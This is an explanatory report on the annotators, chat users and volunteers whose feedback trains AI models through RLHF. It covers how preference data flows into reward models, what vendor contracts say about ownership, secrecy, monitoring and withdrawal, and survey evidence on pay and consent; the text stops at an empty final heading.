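# Consent, credit and withdrawal for the people whose feedback trains AI models

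## Who gives the feedback that trains AI models, and where does it go?

In AI development, human feedback is any judgment by a person that a developer uses to train a model. A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. This makes it fluent, but it also reproduces whatever patterns the text contained, including rude and false ones. To turn it into a chat model, the developer collects people's judgments of its answers (for example, that one is clearer or another is unsafe) and trains it further to produce more of what people preferred. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

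What each person who gave those judgments agreed to, whether anyone credits them and what they can take back depend on how they came to give the judgment and what happened to it afterwards.

### Annotators, chat users and volunteers

A contributor is anyone whose judgment goes into training. Some contributors are annotators, who are paid to write, compare or grade model outputs. Most annotators work through a data vendor, a company that recruits them and sells their work to AI developers. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German government's development agency, describes different kinds of vendor, including open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where scattered contractors pick up tasks one at a time, and outsourcing firms such as Sama, which bring workers together in offices. Microsoft runs its own platform but recruits the workers through outside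 vendors. Uber has begun offering its drivers labelling tasks in its driver app.

Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes generalist annotators, who label everyday material in bulk, from experts such as doctors and lawyers, who judge answers in their own field.

Chat users give feedback without being hired to. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the usual ways of collecting it, which are a thumbs up or down under an answer, or two answers side by side with a request to pick one. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several pictures for each request and uses the one the user selects as training data. Some applications train on such choices directly and others only use them to compare models, according to Lambert, and users can't tell which from the button.

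Volunteers and research participants are the remaining group. Visitors to Arena, a public website, put a question to two models and vote for one answer or declare a tie. Research institutes collect ratings through free demonstrations of their models. A participant in a university study usually signs a consent form, while a visitor to a voting site typically accepts the site's terms.

### From a choice to a chat model

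*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. In the simplest case, the developer's current model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a contributor picks the better one. Records of these choices are called preference data. The choice is relative, so even when both answers are wrong, the contributor has to pick the one that is less wrong.

Next, if several people judged the same pair of answers, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote. Two votes for answer A and one for answer B become a single judgment for A.

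The developer then trains a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 0.405 in favour of A predicts that 60% of people prefer A, because e^0.405 is about 1.5, and odds of 1.5 to 1 are the same as 60 to 40. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

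Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become more probable under the formula. Lambert gives the penalty for one record as −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the model scores A 0.405 higher than B, the penalty is 0.51 for a contributor who chose A and 0.92 for one who chose B. Training on the choice of B also changes the gap 1.5 times as strongly as training on the choice of A. One person's dissent therefore affects the scores, though the developer averages the penalty over the whole dataset and normally goes through the data only once.

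In the last step, the chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chat model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. No contributor takes part in this step, because the reward model scores the answers in their place.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the preference data, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It makes each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

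### One feedback record

A feedback record is one stored judgment and whatever the company keeps about it. Here is an invented example, with a note on which fields standard reward-model training uses.

| Field | Value | Used in training the reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 0048213 | No |
| Contributor code | K-7712 | No |
| Vendor and project | Vendor X, "Kitchen questions" | No |
| Date and time spent | 3 March 2026, 94 seconds | No |
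| Model version | Checkpoint 12 | No |
| Prompt | Can I reheat rice twice? | Yes |
| Answer A | Advises against it and explains the risk from bacteria | Yes |
| Answer B | Says that it is always fine | Yes |
| Choice | A | Yes, to mark A as chosen and B as rejected |
| Strength of preference | 2 on a five-point scale (A better, but not by far) | Usually not |
| Comment | "B could make someone ill" | No |
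| Terms accepted | Vendor X contributor terms, version 4 | No |

The contributor code is a pseudonymous identifier that groups one person's records without showing a name. The vendor keeps a separate list that connects K-7712 to a person and a means of payment. Lambert notes that developers who collect graded answers commonly reduce them to a win or loss before training, so the strength of preference mostly goes unused. A thumbs up rates one answer without comparing it to another. To train on it, a developer can pair a well-rated answer with a worse-rated one to the same prompt, or use a method built for single ratings.

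The terms field would settle a later dispute about permission. Nothing in the training method requires it.

### Where the name drops out

Contributors give feedback through an interface while logged in, so the company knows which account it came from. If the contributor is an annotator, the vendor checks the work, pays for it and bundles it with other people's. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, worth about $500,000. The early batches help settle the instructions, and the buyer throws much of them away. Some contributors' work therefore never reaches a finished model, and they are unlikely to find out.

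The vendor needs the contributor's name for payment but usually doesn't pass it to the developer, who can train without it. The developer may receive a code like K-7712, which helps it spot someone who clicks at random, but engineers don't need the code once they assemble the training set. The link to the person is gone by the time the reward model trains, because the penalty above uses only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. If the developer took a majority vote first, the individual judgments have already merged. After training, the contributor's influence consists of small changes spread across the reward model's parameters and, through its scores, the chat model's.

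A chat user's record goes directly to the developer, without passing through a vendor. The developer keeps the user's judgment linked to their account until it separates the two, a step known as de-linking.

None of this is technically necessary, since a developer could keep the codes in a separate file that lists which records went into which model. Whether it does may depend on what role it thinks contributors play. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case it hardly matters who they are as long as they judge as the designers would. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes, so their expertise or their place in a sample matters. Or they may have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a model should behave. On that view, a developer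 that discards all information about the contributors no longer has grounds for calling them representative.

Outsiders can seldom trace feedback back to the people who gave it or forward to the models it trains. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's investigation for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work, with Amazon alone apparently using 18. Silva worked from public sources, so the true number is probably higher. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with all of its human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, and vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data they bought.

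### Consent, and what it can mean to take it back

Consent is a person's agreement to a particular use of their data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Under an opt-in, a company uses the data only after the person says yes. Under an opt-out, it uses the data unless the person says no, so it treats people who never find the setting as if they had agreed.

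Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it and under what permission. Attribution means crediting a contributor, by name or pseudonym. A developer can record provenance without giving attribution, for example by keeping a full private register of contributors and publishing no names.

The GDPR also distinguishes between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. If a developer dictates the task and a vendor only carries it out, the developer appears to be the controller and the vendor its processor. The vendor is more likely to be the controller for its own payroll and identity checks. This matters to contributors because the controller must answer their requests to see or delete data.

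Withdrawal, the taking back of permission, covers three quite different acts. Suppose that K-7712 changes their mind a year later.

- **Stopping future use.** The developer leaves K-7712's records out of later training runs. Existing models stay as they are, and an existing reward model can go on shaping new chat models unless the developer retires it too.
- **Deleting stored records.** The vendor and the developer erase their copies. They can only do so if something still connects the copies to K-7712, so thorough de-linking protects a contributor's privacy and at the same time makes their records hard to find. Erasing a record does not alter any model that has already learned from it.
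- **Removing the effect on a model.** The developer retrains without the records, or tries unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used certain data. No single parameter holds K-7712's opinion about rice, which is what makes this hard.

The mildest of these remedies, an order to stop using a record, may come too late to have much effect. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers in it come from the model in training or a closely related one, so developers collect fresh comparisons as their models change. A year-old record has probably already had most of its influence on training, and an order to stop using it may make almost no difference to the developer or the contributor. People who are promised that they can withdraw at any time therefore have reason to ask which of the three remedies the company means.

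### How many annotators there are, and what developers still buy

There is no good worldwide count of annotators. GIZ refers to "millions" of data workers, a group that also includes content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media. The World Bank's 2023 estimate of 154 to 435 million, sometimes cited in this context, covers online gig workers of every kind, from translators to designers.

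Figures for single companies are firmer, though they measure different things. The vendor Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb announced legal complaints against the vendor Scale AI in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, which puts the number of freelance workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform at more than 900,000. That number may well include people who signed up but rarely work.

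*The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), an Oxford Economics study that Scale AI commissioned, estimated that the industry gave nearly 200,000 people in the United States alone a chance to earn in 2024, after adjusting for those who work on several platforms. I am guessing, but the totals fit a workforce in which well over a million people have signed up somewhere and far fewer work in a given week.

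Developers now get part of their preference data from other AI models, but do not disclose how much. In some subjects, a program can do the judging. It can check a sum, for example, and mark the correct answer as chosen and the incorrect one as rejected. But Lambert reports that professional workforces still produce the datasets behind the most popular models. Besides comparisons, developers buy prompts, which determine the topics a model is trained on, and tasks at the limit of what models can do. Demand for mathematics and coding is so high that buyers have to book the work weeks ahead.

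According to Oxford Economics, developers also want recordings of people at work, such as an engineer debugging code or an office worker switching between applications, to train models that carry out whole tasks. Silva writes that they also pay people to test chatbots already on the market for false or harmful answers. Much of this work requires trained professionals. In the Oxford Economics survey of American annotators, 84% held at least a bachelor's degree, about double the share in the overall US workforce.

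## What do paid annotators sign?

Most paid annotators get standard terms on a website, which they can only accept or decline. Moonvalley's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* (2025) takes effect when a person clicks "I Accept" or first opens one of the company's platforms, whichever comes first, so it can begin before the person has read it. In a later clause, the annotator agrees that both parties negotiated the text.

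Anyone can read the whole agreement used by Moonvalley, a Toronto company that makes video-generating models, online. The *Annotator Master Services Agreement* of Claru AI, a vendor owned by the AI developer Reka, matches it almost word for word, apart from a long extra section on data. Both companies presumably started from the same template, so the match is weak evidence of what the rest of the industry does.

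At Mercor, contractors must sign an offer letter before they can open the other documents, which include a worker agreement and a "Confidential Information and Inventions Assignment Agreement". They can read each one in full before signing and may still decline, but Mercor will not remove or change a clause for anyone because, it says, identical terms are fair and consistent. A contractor who thinks a clause is unfair can write to the support team, which passes the complaint to the lawyers "if deemed necessary". Contractors can download what they signed even after a contract ends, whereas some African content moderators had to use data protection law to recover their contracts.

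### Ownership and credit

Moonvalley's annotators "irrevocably" assign to the company everything they produce for it. This includes labels, ratings, notes and explanations, as well as ideas and know-how that come out of the work. If K-7712, the contributor in the earlier example, had judged the rice answers on these terms, the choice of answer A and the comment that B could make someone ill would both belong to the company. The clause transfers whatever rights exist in a bare choice of A over B, though the law may not recognize any.

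The rights transfer to the company as soon as the annotator creates the work. The company then has 30 days to review the work and up to 60 more to pay for it. If it rejects the work and ends the project for that reason, it owes the annotator nothing, and no clause gives the rights back.

Moonvalley's annotators give up the right to credit in the same section. Many countries give authors moral rights, which include the right to be named on a work and to object when someone distorts it. The annotators waive these and, separately, "any rights to be named as author or creator". The company could still choose to credit them, but they have no grounds for demanding it.

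Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* has the same result but uses a different legal mechanism. Workers agree that what they produce is a "work made for hire", a category of US copyright law in which the party that ordered the work counts as its author from the start. Contractors' work fits that category only in limited cases, so the agreement includes an assignment as a fallback. The rights go to the requester, the customer who posted the task, and the worker also waives moral rights. *Is Outlier AI a Scam?* (Martisiute, 2026), a review for the privacy company DeleteMe, reports that contributors on Scale AI's Outlier platform assign everything they create to Outlier, or give it a perpetual and irrevocable licence where an assignment fails.

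Moonvalley's annotators agree once to let the company train any AI model on their work for any purpose, and they have no rights in the results. Moonvalley may also transfer the agreement to any other company without telling them. Claru AI takes a permanent licence over everything an annotator sends through the platform, including messages and suggestions, "for any purpose whatsoever". It can pass this material on to clients without notice or extra pay.

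### Earlier work and academic papers

Clauses on earlier work matter more now than when most tasks were simple labelling, because professionals bring their own work to these jobs. Moonvalley lets annotators keep ownership of anything they made before they joined. But if some of it goes into a deliverable, or is "necessary or desirable" for using one, the company gets a free, permanent licence to use it, sell it and let others do the same.

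Suppose a chemist, paid to write hard exam questions, adapts a problem from her published paper. If she holds the copyright, she keeps it, and Moonvalley gets a permanent right to exploit the part she used. If a journal holds the copyright, she is worse off, because she has promised that her work infringes nobody's rights and that she will cover the company's legal costs if someone makes a claim. Her liability is unlimited, while Moonvalley's liability to her is capped at the fee for that project.

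It is less clear whether the company would own papers she writes later. It owns ideas and writings "related to" the services if she creates them under or in connection with the agreement. An unrelated chemistry paper seems to fall outside this clause on any sensible reading. A paper on how to write questions that AI models get wrong could fall within it, and she has separately agreed not to publish anything about the company's annotation methods.

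An academic would normally deal with this by listing existing papers and current projects as exclusions before signing. Mercor refuses to amend its agreements, so an academic worried about the clauses can only email the support team or turn down the job.

### Secrecy about the work and the client

At Moonvalley, everything an annotator sees on the platform is confidential, including instructions, quality standards and client information. The duty lasts until five years after the agreement ends. Annotators may speak to their own lawyer and may disclose what a court compels them to. The agreement has no express exception for talking to a union or a journalist, or for going voluntarily to a regulator, although the law may protect some of these disclosures. Annotators also promise not to use what they learned to "advise others on data labeling best practices", a service that experienced annotators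 might hope to sell.

Secrecy also affects withdrawal. Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which also apply to Scale AI's other platforms, forbid contributors from keeping records or logs about project materials outside the company's systems, or saving those materials on their own devices. A contributor who follows the rules therefore has no list of what they contributed, and if they later want their judgments deleted or credited, they depend on the company's records to find them. Martisiute advises Outlier workers to keep screenshots of finished tasks and promised pay. This is sensible in a pay dispute, but a screenshot that shows the task itself would break the rules.

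Contributors on Outlier may not reveal who the customers are, and Claru AI's annotators may not try to find out who the clients are. The section of Claru AI's contract that sets this rule also lets each client enforce it directly against the annotator, who could therefore face a legal claim from a company they were forbidden to identify.

Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that vendors commonly advertise projects under nicknames, without naming the client, and that workers often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accept a task. One project on the Telus platform, "Spoofy Doo", paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security camera footage. Dias also describes an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found that African gig workers had unknowingly helped the US military through the vendor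 Appen, a supplier to a secret unit called Big Safari. Workers who object to military work can't refuse it if they don't know who it is for.

Secrecy also limits informal credit. Moonvalley's annotators need written approval before they mention the company in interviews, public announcements or promotional material, and a freelancer's public profile could count as promotional. Mercor's contractors, by contrast, can download a signed letter confirming that they took part in a project, with the dates and pay rate. This private credit helps with job applications but doesn't attach the contractor's name to the dataset.

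### Monitoring

Moonvalley's agreement lets the company record annotators' keystrokes, screens, locations and working patterns. Annotators consent to this with the same click that gives them access to work, and the agreement offers no way to refuse the monitoring and keep the job. Claru AI's agreement has the same clause and also lets the company share personal information, including these recordings, identity documents and bank details, with clients and service providers as it sees fit.

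Toloka (2026), a Dutch vendor that also runs the Mindrift platform, sets narrower limits. It uses time-tracking software to calculate pay and detect fraud, and promises not to use it to score productivity, discipline people or watch them continuously. But a later clause allows Toloka to collect keystrokes and internet usage on certain tasks, so the data it collects about a person depends on which tasks they accept. People can withdraw their consent to identity and background checks at any time, but Toloka may then close their account if it needs the checks.

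Through this monitoring, a vendor collects data about annotators in addition to the judgments that train a model. Annotators may care more about getting those recordings deleted than about an old rating.

### What happens when an annotator leaves

Moonvalley's agreement gives annotators no way to stop future use of their work, have it deleted or undo its effect on a model. The assignment of rights and the duty of secrecy continue after the contract ends, and the company keeps the work. A departing annotator must return any copies and, if asked, help hand the work over to someone else at the annotator's own expense.

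The agreement gives the annotator no express right to end it, though a court might well find an implied one. Moonvalley may end it without cause on 30 days' notice, or immediately after 90 days of inactivity. An annotator can stop accepting projects, but the five years of secrecy start when the contract ends, and it is unclear when that happens if Moonvalley never formally closes the account.

Moonvalley bars its annotators from doing similar work for a competitor for a year after they leave. Claru AI dropped this ban, perhaps because California law governs its agreement and makes most such bans void. Toloka also lets people work for competitors. Mercor's *Terms of service*, an older document, bars workers for two years from doing paid or unpaid work for any client Mercor introduced them to, unless Mercor agrees in writing.

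Mercor lets contractors delete their accounts and personal data, but only once they have no active contract, unanswered offer or payment in progress. Its deletion instructions don't cover judgments that clients have already received. Claru AI states that it need not delete anything after the contract ends unless the law requires it, but accepts that annotators keep any data protection rights that a contract can't waive, including those under the GDPR. In Scale AI's *Privacy Policy*, the company and its affiliates accept the role of controller "where applicable", so Outlier contributors have an obvious place to send a request. Many annotators have only these legal rights over their data, because their contracts don't grant any.

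The terms can also change after an annotator accepts them. Moonvalley and Claru AI notify annotators of material changes and treat continued use of the platform as agreement. Mercor's older terms allow changes without prior notice, though the company promises its best efforts to tell people. In Remotasks' *Community Guidelines*, Scale AI promises contributors advance notice of changes that may affect their work or pay. An annotator who rejects new terms has to stop working, and stopping doesn't restore the rights they have already signed away.

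The table sets the main terms side by side.

| Vendor | The work and credit for it | Secrecy and monitoring | Leaving and disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonvalley | Company owns everything from creation; annotator waives credit | Secrecy until five years after the end; keystroke and screen recording | One-year ban on similar work for competitors; New York courts, no jury |
| Claru AI | Same, plus a permanent licence over everything submitted | Same, plus a ban on identifying clients | Free to work for competitors; California courts, no jury |
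| Outlier | Company owns the work, with a permanent licence as fallback | No naming of customers, no private records of projects | Arbitration and no class actions for US users |
| Toloka | Part payment for the usable parts of rejected work | Time tracking; keystrokes and internet use on some tasks | Free to work for competitors; arbitration |
| Mercor | Inventions assignment agreement; letter confirming participation | Standard confidentiality agreement that contractors can't amend | Older terms bar work for introduced clients for two years |

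### Why vendors want assignment and secrecy

The vendors have a reasonable case for the core of these terms. A developer that spends millions of dollars on a dataset wants to be sure no contributor can later claim a share of it or block its use. If each annotator kept some rights, the developer would have to check thousands of permissions before every training run and whenever it sold or reused the data. When annotators assign all their rights to the vendor, which then passes them on, the developer gets what lawyers call clean title.

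Secrecy protects the buyer's plans, because the questions that annotators receive can show what a developer's next model is meant to do and where the current one fails. Outlier presents its rules as following from its promises to customers ("We take our confidentiality obligations to our clients seriously"), and customers do seem to care. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Outlier's parent company, Google quickly cut ties with Scale AI, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy and data. Silva recounts in the SOMO investigation that Google had reportedly brought in about $150 million, around a fifth of Scale AI's revenue.

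This argument doesn't justify everything in the contracts. A buyer needs the rights to the work, but it can have them and still let a vendor publish a list of contributors who want to be named, without mentioning the client or the project. Clean title doesn't require a ban on working for competitors either, as Claru AI and Toloka show. The need to keep a project confidential while a model is in development is a weak reason to withhold the client's name from annotators, who have already signed a promise of secrecy.

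### How much the large technology companies decide

Annotators sign with vendors, but vendors write their terms with customers in mind. Silva used press reports, union statements and company publications to investigate how much influence those customers have. The investigation's title accuses large technology companies of setting unfair terms. Some vendors get between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client, while these companies spread their work over many vendors and can easily move it.

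Appen's US workers who were training Google's model won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour in 2023. The following year, Google ended its contract with Appen, saying it wanted to be more efficient. The contract had supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue, and Appen cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees. The timing is consistent with punishment for the pay rise but doesn't prove it.

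Silva relied on Fairwork for information on working conditions. Fairwork is a research project that scores vendors after interviewing workers and managers, and it had assessed only four of the 30 vendors. All four scored below 5 out of 10, only two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. The sample is small, and Fairwork may not have picked typical vendors.

Most of this evidence concerns pay and job security. The closest evidence on contract wording comes from Amazon's cloud marketplace, where customers can hire data vendors. Amazon screens those vendors for cybersecurity, technology controls and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no sign that Amazon checks their labour conditions. The study doesn't show that any large company dictated a clause on ownership or credit.

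Silva put the findings to seven companies and reports answers from three. Amazon pointed to its supply chain standards, which require suppliers to treat workers with dignity and respect. Appen said new pay rates give all contributors at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI called Fairwork's scoring "overly subjective in key areas" and said its own safeguards keep earnings at or above local minimum wages. It also said there was no evidence that Meta's investment had affected contributors' earnings, and did not confirm that it works for Amazon.

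### Contractor status and the lawsuits over pay

Every agreement in the table treats the annotator as an independent contractor. Mercor doesn't convert contracts into permanent jobs. DataAnnotation, which Surge AI runs, calls its workers contractors in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. On HumanSignal's platform, people accept contractor status by signing up or completing tasks. Laws that give employees a right to a minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks don't cover contractors.

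In California a contract can't settle the matter. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* explains the state's "ABC test", under which a worker counts as an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

- The worker is free from the company's control in doing the work.
- The work lies outside the company's usual business.
- The worker is customarily engaged in an independent trade or occupation.

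Toloka's terms follow this test closely. Its users declare that they are "customarily engaged in an independently established trade", that their business is "separate and distinct" from Toloka's and that they alone control how they work. Toloka presumably wrote these terms with tests like California's in mind. Such declarations may help a company in court, but a judge looks at how the work is done.

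The condition about usual business looks hardest for a data vendor to meet, because selling annotations is its business. A vendor might reply that it only runs a marketplace for customers and freelancers. Scale AI's *Legacy Product Terms* are consistent with that reply, since they tell customers that the company can't control the quality of the output and isn't responsible for what "Remote Workers" do. On control, Scale AI can point out that contributors choose when and how much they work, but vendors set the training, the quality scores and the rules on who may discuss a project with whom.

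Clarkson Law Firm filed a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a group, against Scale AI and its subsidiaries in San Francisco in December 2024, and another against Surge AI in the same court in May 2025. Both complaints allege that the companies deliberately misclassified workers and failed to pay the minimum wage, overtime, training time and expenses. Clarkson, which represents the workers, says established law favours them, but reports no judgment or settlement in either case. According to Martisiute, the plaintiffs against Scale AI also allege that the company tracked their browser history and mouse movements, and frequently removed people from Outlier for asking about pay on Slack channels.

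Arbitration clauses may keep many such claims out of court. Martisiute reports that Outlier's US users agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator and give up the right to join a class action. A company with such a clause can ask a judge to stop a class action and send each worker to a separate private hearing. Few people will go through that over a few hundred dollars. An annotator with a complaint about how Outlier used their work would face the same obstacle. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private, so one person's success would do little to help the next.

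Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal in April that workers had sued Mercor over its handling of their personal information (*Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). This lawsuit is closer to the question of what annotators can take back than the wage disputes are.

If annotators won the wage cases, they would get back pay and the protections of employment, but they wouldn't get credit or a way to withdraw their work. Under US copyright law, an employer automatically owns what employees create as part of their jobs, so vendors would have less need of the assignment clause if the courts decided that annotators had been employees.

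## Is annotators' consent informed and free?

An annotator who clicks "I Accept" has agreed, but how much the agreement means depends on what they knew and what they would have lost by refusing. In annotation work, consent is informed if the person knows the task, the client, how the client will use the results, and the risks. It is free if the person can refuse without serious consequences.

Consent can be more or less informed and more or less free, and annotators give it several times. They agree to a contract, then to a project, then to each task, and sometimes to a separate form about disturbing material. An annotator can fully understand a task, such as picking the better of two answers, without knowing who wants the result. Turning down one task may cost a few dollars, but turning down a project can mean weeks without work.

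### Who has asked the annotators

No public list of annotators exists from which to draw a representative sample, so researchers have found people in other ways. In the United States, the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, ran a survey and published the results in September 2025 as *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Their invitation, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, said that the findings would support worker organisations.

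AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on two reporters' interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Fairwork's *Cloudwork Ratings* (2025) gives 16 online work platforms scores out of ten, based on a worker survey, published contracts and any evidence the platforms' managers agreed to supply. The GIZ and Oxford Economics studies, cited earlier for the size and make-up of the workforce, also cover working conditions and motives.

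| Study | Whom it draws on | How the researchers found them | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 US data workers, 15 of whom gave interviews | Social media and worker networks | People with complaints may answer more readily |
| AlgorithmWatch | Over 50 interviewees, nearly all training language models | Reporters contacted more than 200 workers on four continents | Gives individual accounts and few counts |
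| GIZ | 38 experts and three regional consultations | Literature, recommendations and the researchers' networks | Not a survey of workers; much of it concerns content moderators |
| Fairwork | 776 workers in 100 countries | Mostly through the platforms themselves | Includes freelance and translation sites; not representative |
| Oxford Economics | 914 US annotators on Outlier | Emails to a random selection of Outlier's annotators | Scale AI paid for it and advised on the questions; no response rate |

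The two American surveys cover different parts of the industry. Outlier's annotators are contractors, whereas about four in five respondents to the union survey worked for vendors such as Telus and GlobalLogic as employees, many of them part-time.

### The task, the client and the purpose

Many annotators don't know what standard the vendor will judge their work by. Only 14% of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey found the criteria for staying in good standing completely clear. The organisations also report that 87% regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for, but this overstates their result, because the figure seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never". In the same survey, 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

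Whether annotators know who the client is varies by employer. Several raters at Telus and GlobalLogic told the union's interviewers that they worked on Google products. Outlier uses code names to hide its clients, and a language specialist there told AlgorithmWatch that the rules forbid contributors even to discuss who they suspect the clients are. None of these studies gives the share of annotators who know their client, so it is unclear how common the secrecy is.

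Annotators know least about what happens to their work afterwards. Participants in GIZ's consultation on Africa described annotators who draw boxes and outlines around objects in images without being told what the dataset is for, how it will be used or what risks it involves. Knowing the platform doesn't help much. One worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk told the union's interviewers about labelling satellite images and wondering what they were for, with no way to check. An Outlier contractor, who couldn't check either, assumed that the work would end up in warfare and policing, and regretted it.

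A company that buys preference data for one chatbot may later reuse it in products it hasn't planned yet, so it can't tell annotators every use in advance. It could still name the broad kind of use, such as a consumer chatbot or a military system, and tell annotators if that changed. The broad kind of use probably matters most to people with moral objections.

Vendors also vary in how clearly they explain their own terms. Fairwork found evidence of clear and accessible terms at seven of the 16 platforms it assessed. The seven included Prolific, which many academics use to recruit participants, but not Appen, Clickworker, Amazon Mechanical Turk or Scale AI's Remotasks. Fairwork awards a point only where it finds proof, so a missing point can mean that a company didn't answer its questions.

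### Warnings about disturbing material

Some annotators must read or watch violent and abusive material, often so that a model can learn to refuse or detect it. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for such content. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. That is between 12 and 18 people, depending on whether the percentage is of all respondents or only of those asked to sign a form.

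In the interviews, a contractor on Google projects described queues of material that included racism, mutilation, suicide and the sexual abuse of children. At first, workers had no choice about entering these queues. Later the company told them they had to sign a form agreeing to sensitive topics. Anyone who wanted to leave a task partway through had to ask a team leader. Workers learn from such a form roughly what they may see, so their consent is better informed, but the form doesn't make it free.

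Even where workers can opt out of sensitive tasks, doing so may cost them income. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying said that without sensitive tasks there might be no tasks at all. 62% of respondents said their employer provided no mental health services, and only 1% reported a time limit on sensitive work. In Indonesia, according to GIZ, wellness breaks count against a worker's productivity score, or the worker has to make up the time unpaid. GIZ's worst accounts of trauma come from content moderators, who may see graphic posts all day. These accounts are a poor guide to the risks of comparing chatbot answers about cookery or tax.

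Data vendors did better in the Fairwork ratings on reducing health and safety risks than on most other points. Appen, Prolific and Remotasks all earned that point.

### Unpaid time

The hourly rate is one of the main facts annotators rely on when accepting work, but unpaid hours can make it misleading. AlgorithmWatch interviewed a literature student in Brighton who started on Outlier at $15 an hour, just above the British minimum wage at the time. Over three months, he spent about 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training. Even if he was paid the full rate for every paid hour, he earned $540 for 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour. Other Outlier workers estimated that, counting all their unpaid time, they earned about $7 an hour in Germany, less than $5 in the United States and around $4 in Portugal.

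Some of Outlier's British advertisements warned that lower rates could apply to onboarding and overtime, but at least one didn't mention that the onboarding rate could be zero. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's allegations of wage theft but didn't answer its specific questions.

Time limits also make pay uncertain. When the timer on a task runs out, contributors can abandon it or carry on at a reduced rate, and on some projects they get nothing if they still haven't finished when the extra time is up. An American worker lost two hours' pay this way because one of the two errors the system had flagged was impossible to find. People who accept such a task know the maximum pay but not whether they will be paid at all.

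Employees have similar problems. Two-thirds of respondents to the union survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. 53% were not paid for the tests that qualify people for work. Unpaid training was more common among contractors (56%) than among full-time employees (10%). Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their hourly pay including waiting time. Of these, 73% believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point, but people who suspect they are underpaid are the most likely to do this calculation.

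Unpaid preparation also makes it harder to refuse later. Someone who has spent six hours qualifying for a project loses that time if they leave, so they have a reason to accept conditions they would have refused at the start. Vendors can change this fairly easily. Appen, for example, cut the number of its unpaid assessments while Fairwork was evaluating it.

### What it costs to say no

Many annotators turn down some tasks. In the union survey, more than 60% of respondents with time targets at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the target was too short. But a client can take away that option. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialist answers that they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they understood instead.

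Larger refusals are riskier because annotators depend on the vendor for the next task. Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. One former Outlier worker was locked out for three months, with no formal way to appeal, until a friendly manager stepped in. Fairwork found evidence of a proper process for contesting such decisions at eight platforms, but not at Appen, Remotasks, Clickworker, Prolific or Mechanical Turk. GIZ reports that employers in Kenya set contracts to expire before workers qualify for regular benefits, which makes it easy to get rid of someone who complains.

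Vendors also suspend people for low scores and suspected fraud, so not all of these suspensions are punishments for refusing. None of the studies counts how often a refusal leads to a loss of work.

Because the sample is self-selected, the survey can't show how common unpaid suspensions are across the industry. If workers who had been suspended were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, a true rate of about 18% would produce the survey's 31%. If they were half as likely to answer, perhaps because they had left the industry and its online groups, the true rate would be about 47%. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem. The survey does show that unpaid suspensions happen at several vendors and how people experience them.

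How much income a person can afford to lose depends largely on what else they have coming in. In the union survey, 45% had no other job and a quarter relied on public assistance. The Outlier annotators whom Oxford Economics surveyed look more secure, since half had another job or a business. Asked what they would do without annotation work, with several answers allowed, 93% said they would look for other income, 39% would cut their spending, 16% would run down their savings and 13% would take on debt. Losing the work would therefore hurt a sizeable minority. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) adds that better-paid annotators now include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and graduates with advanced degrees who can't find jobs.

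### Why people choose the work anyway

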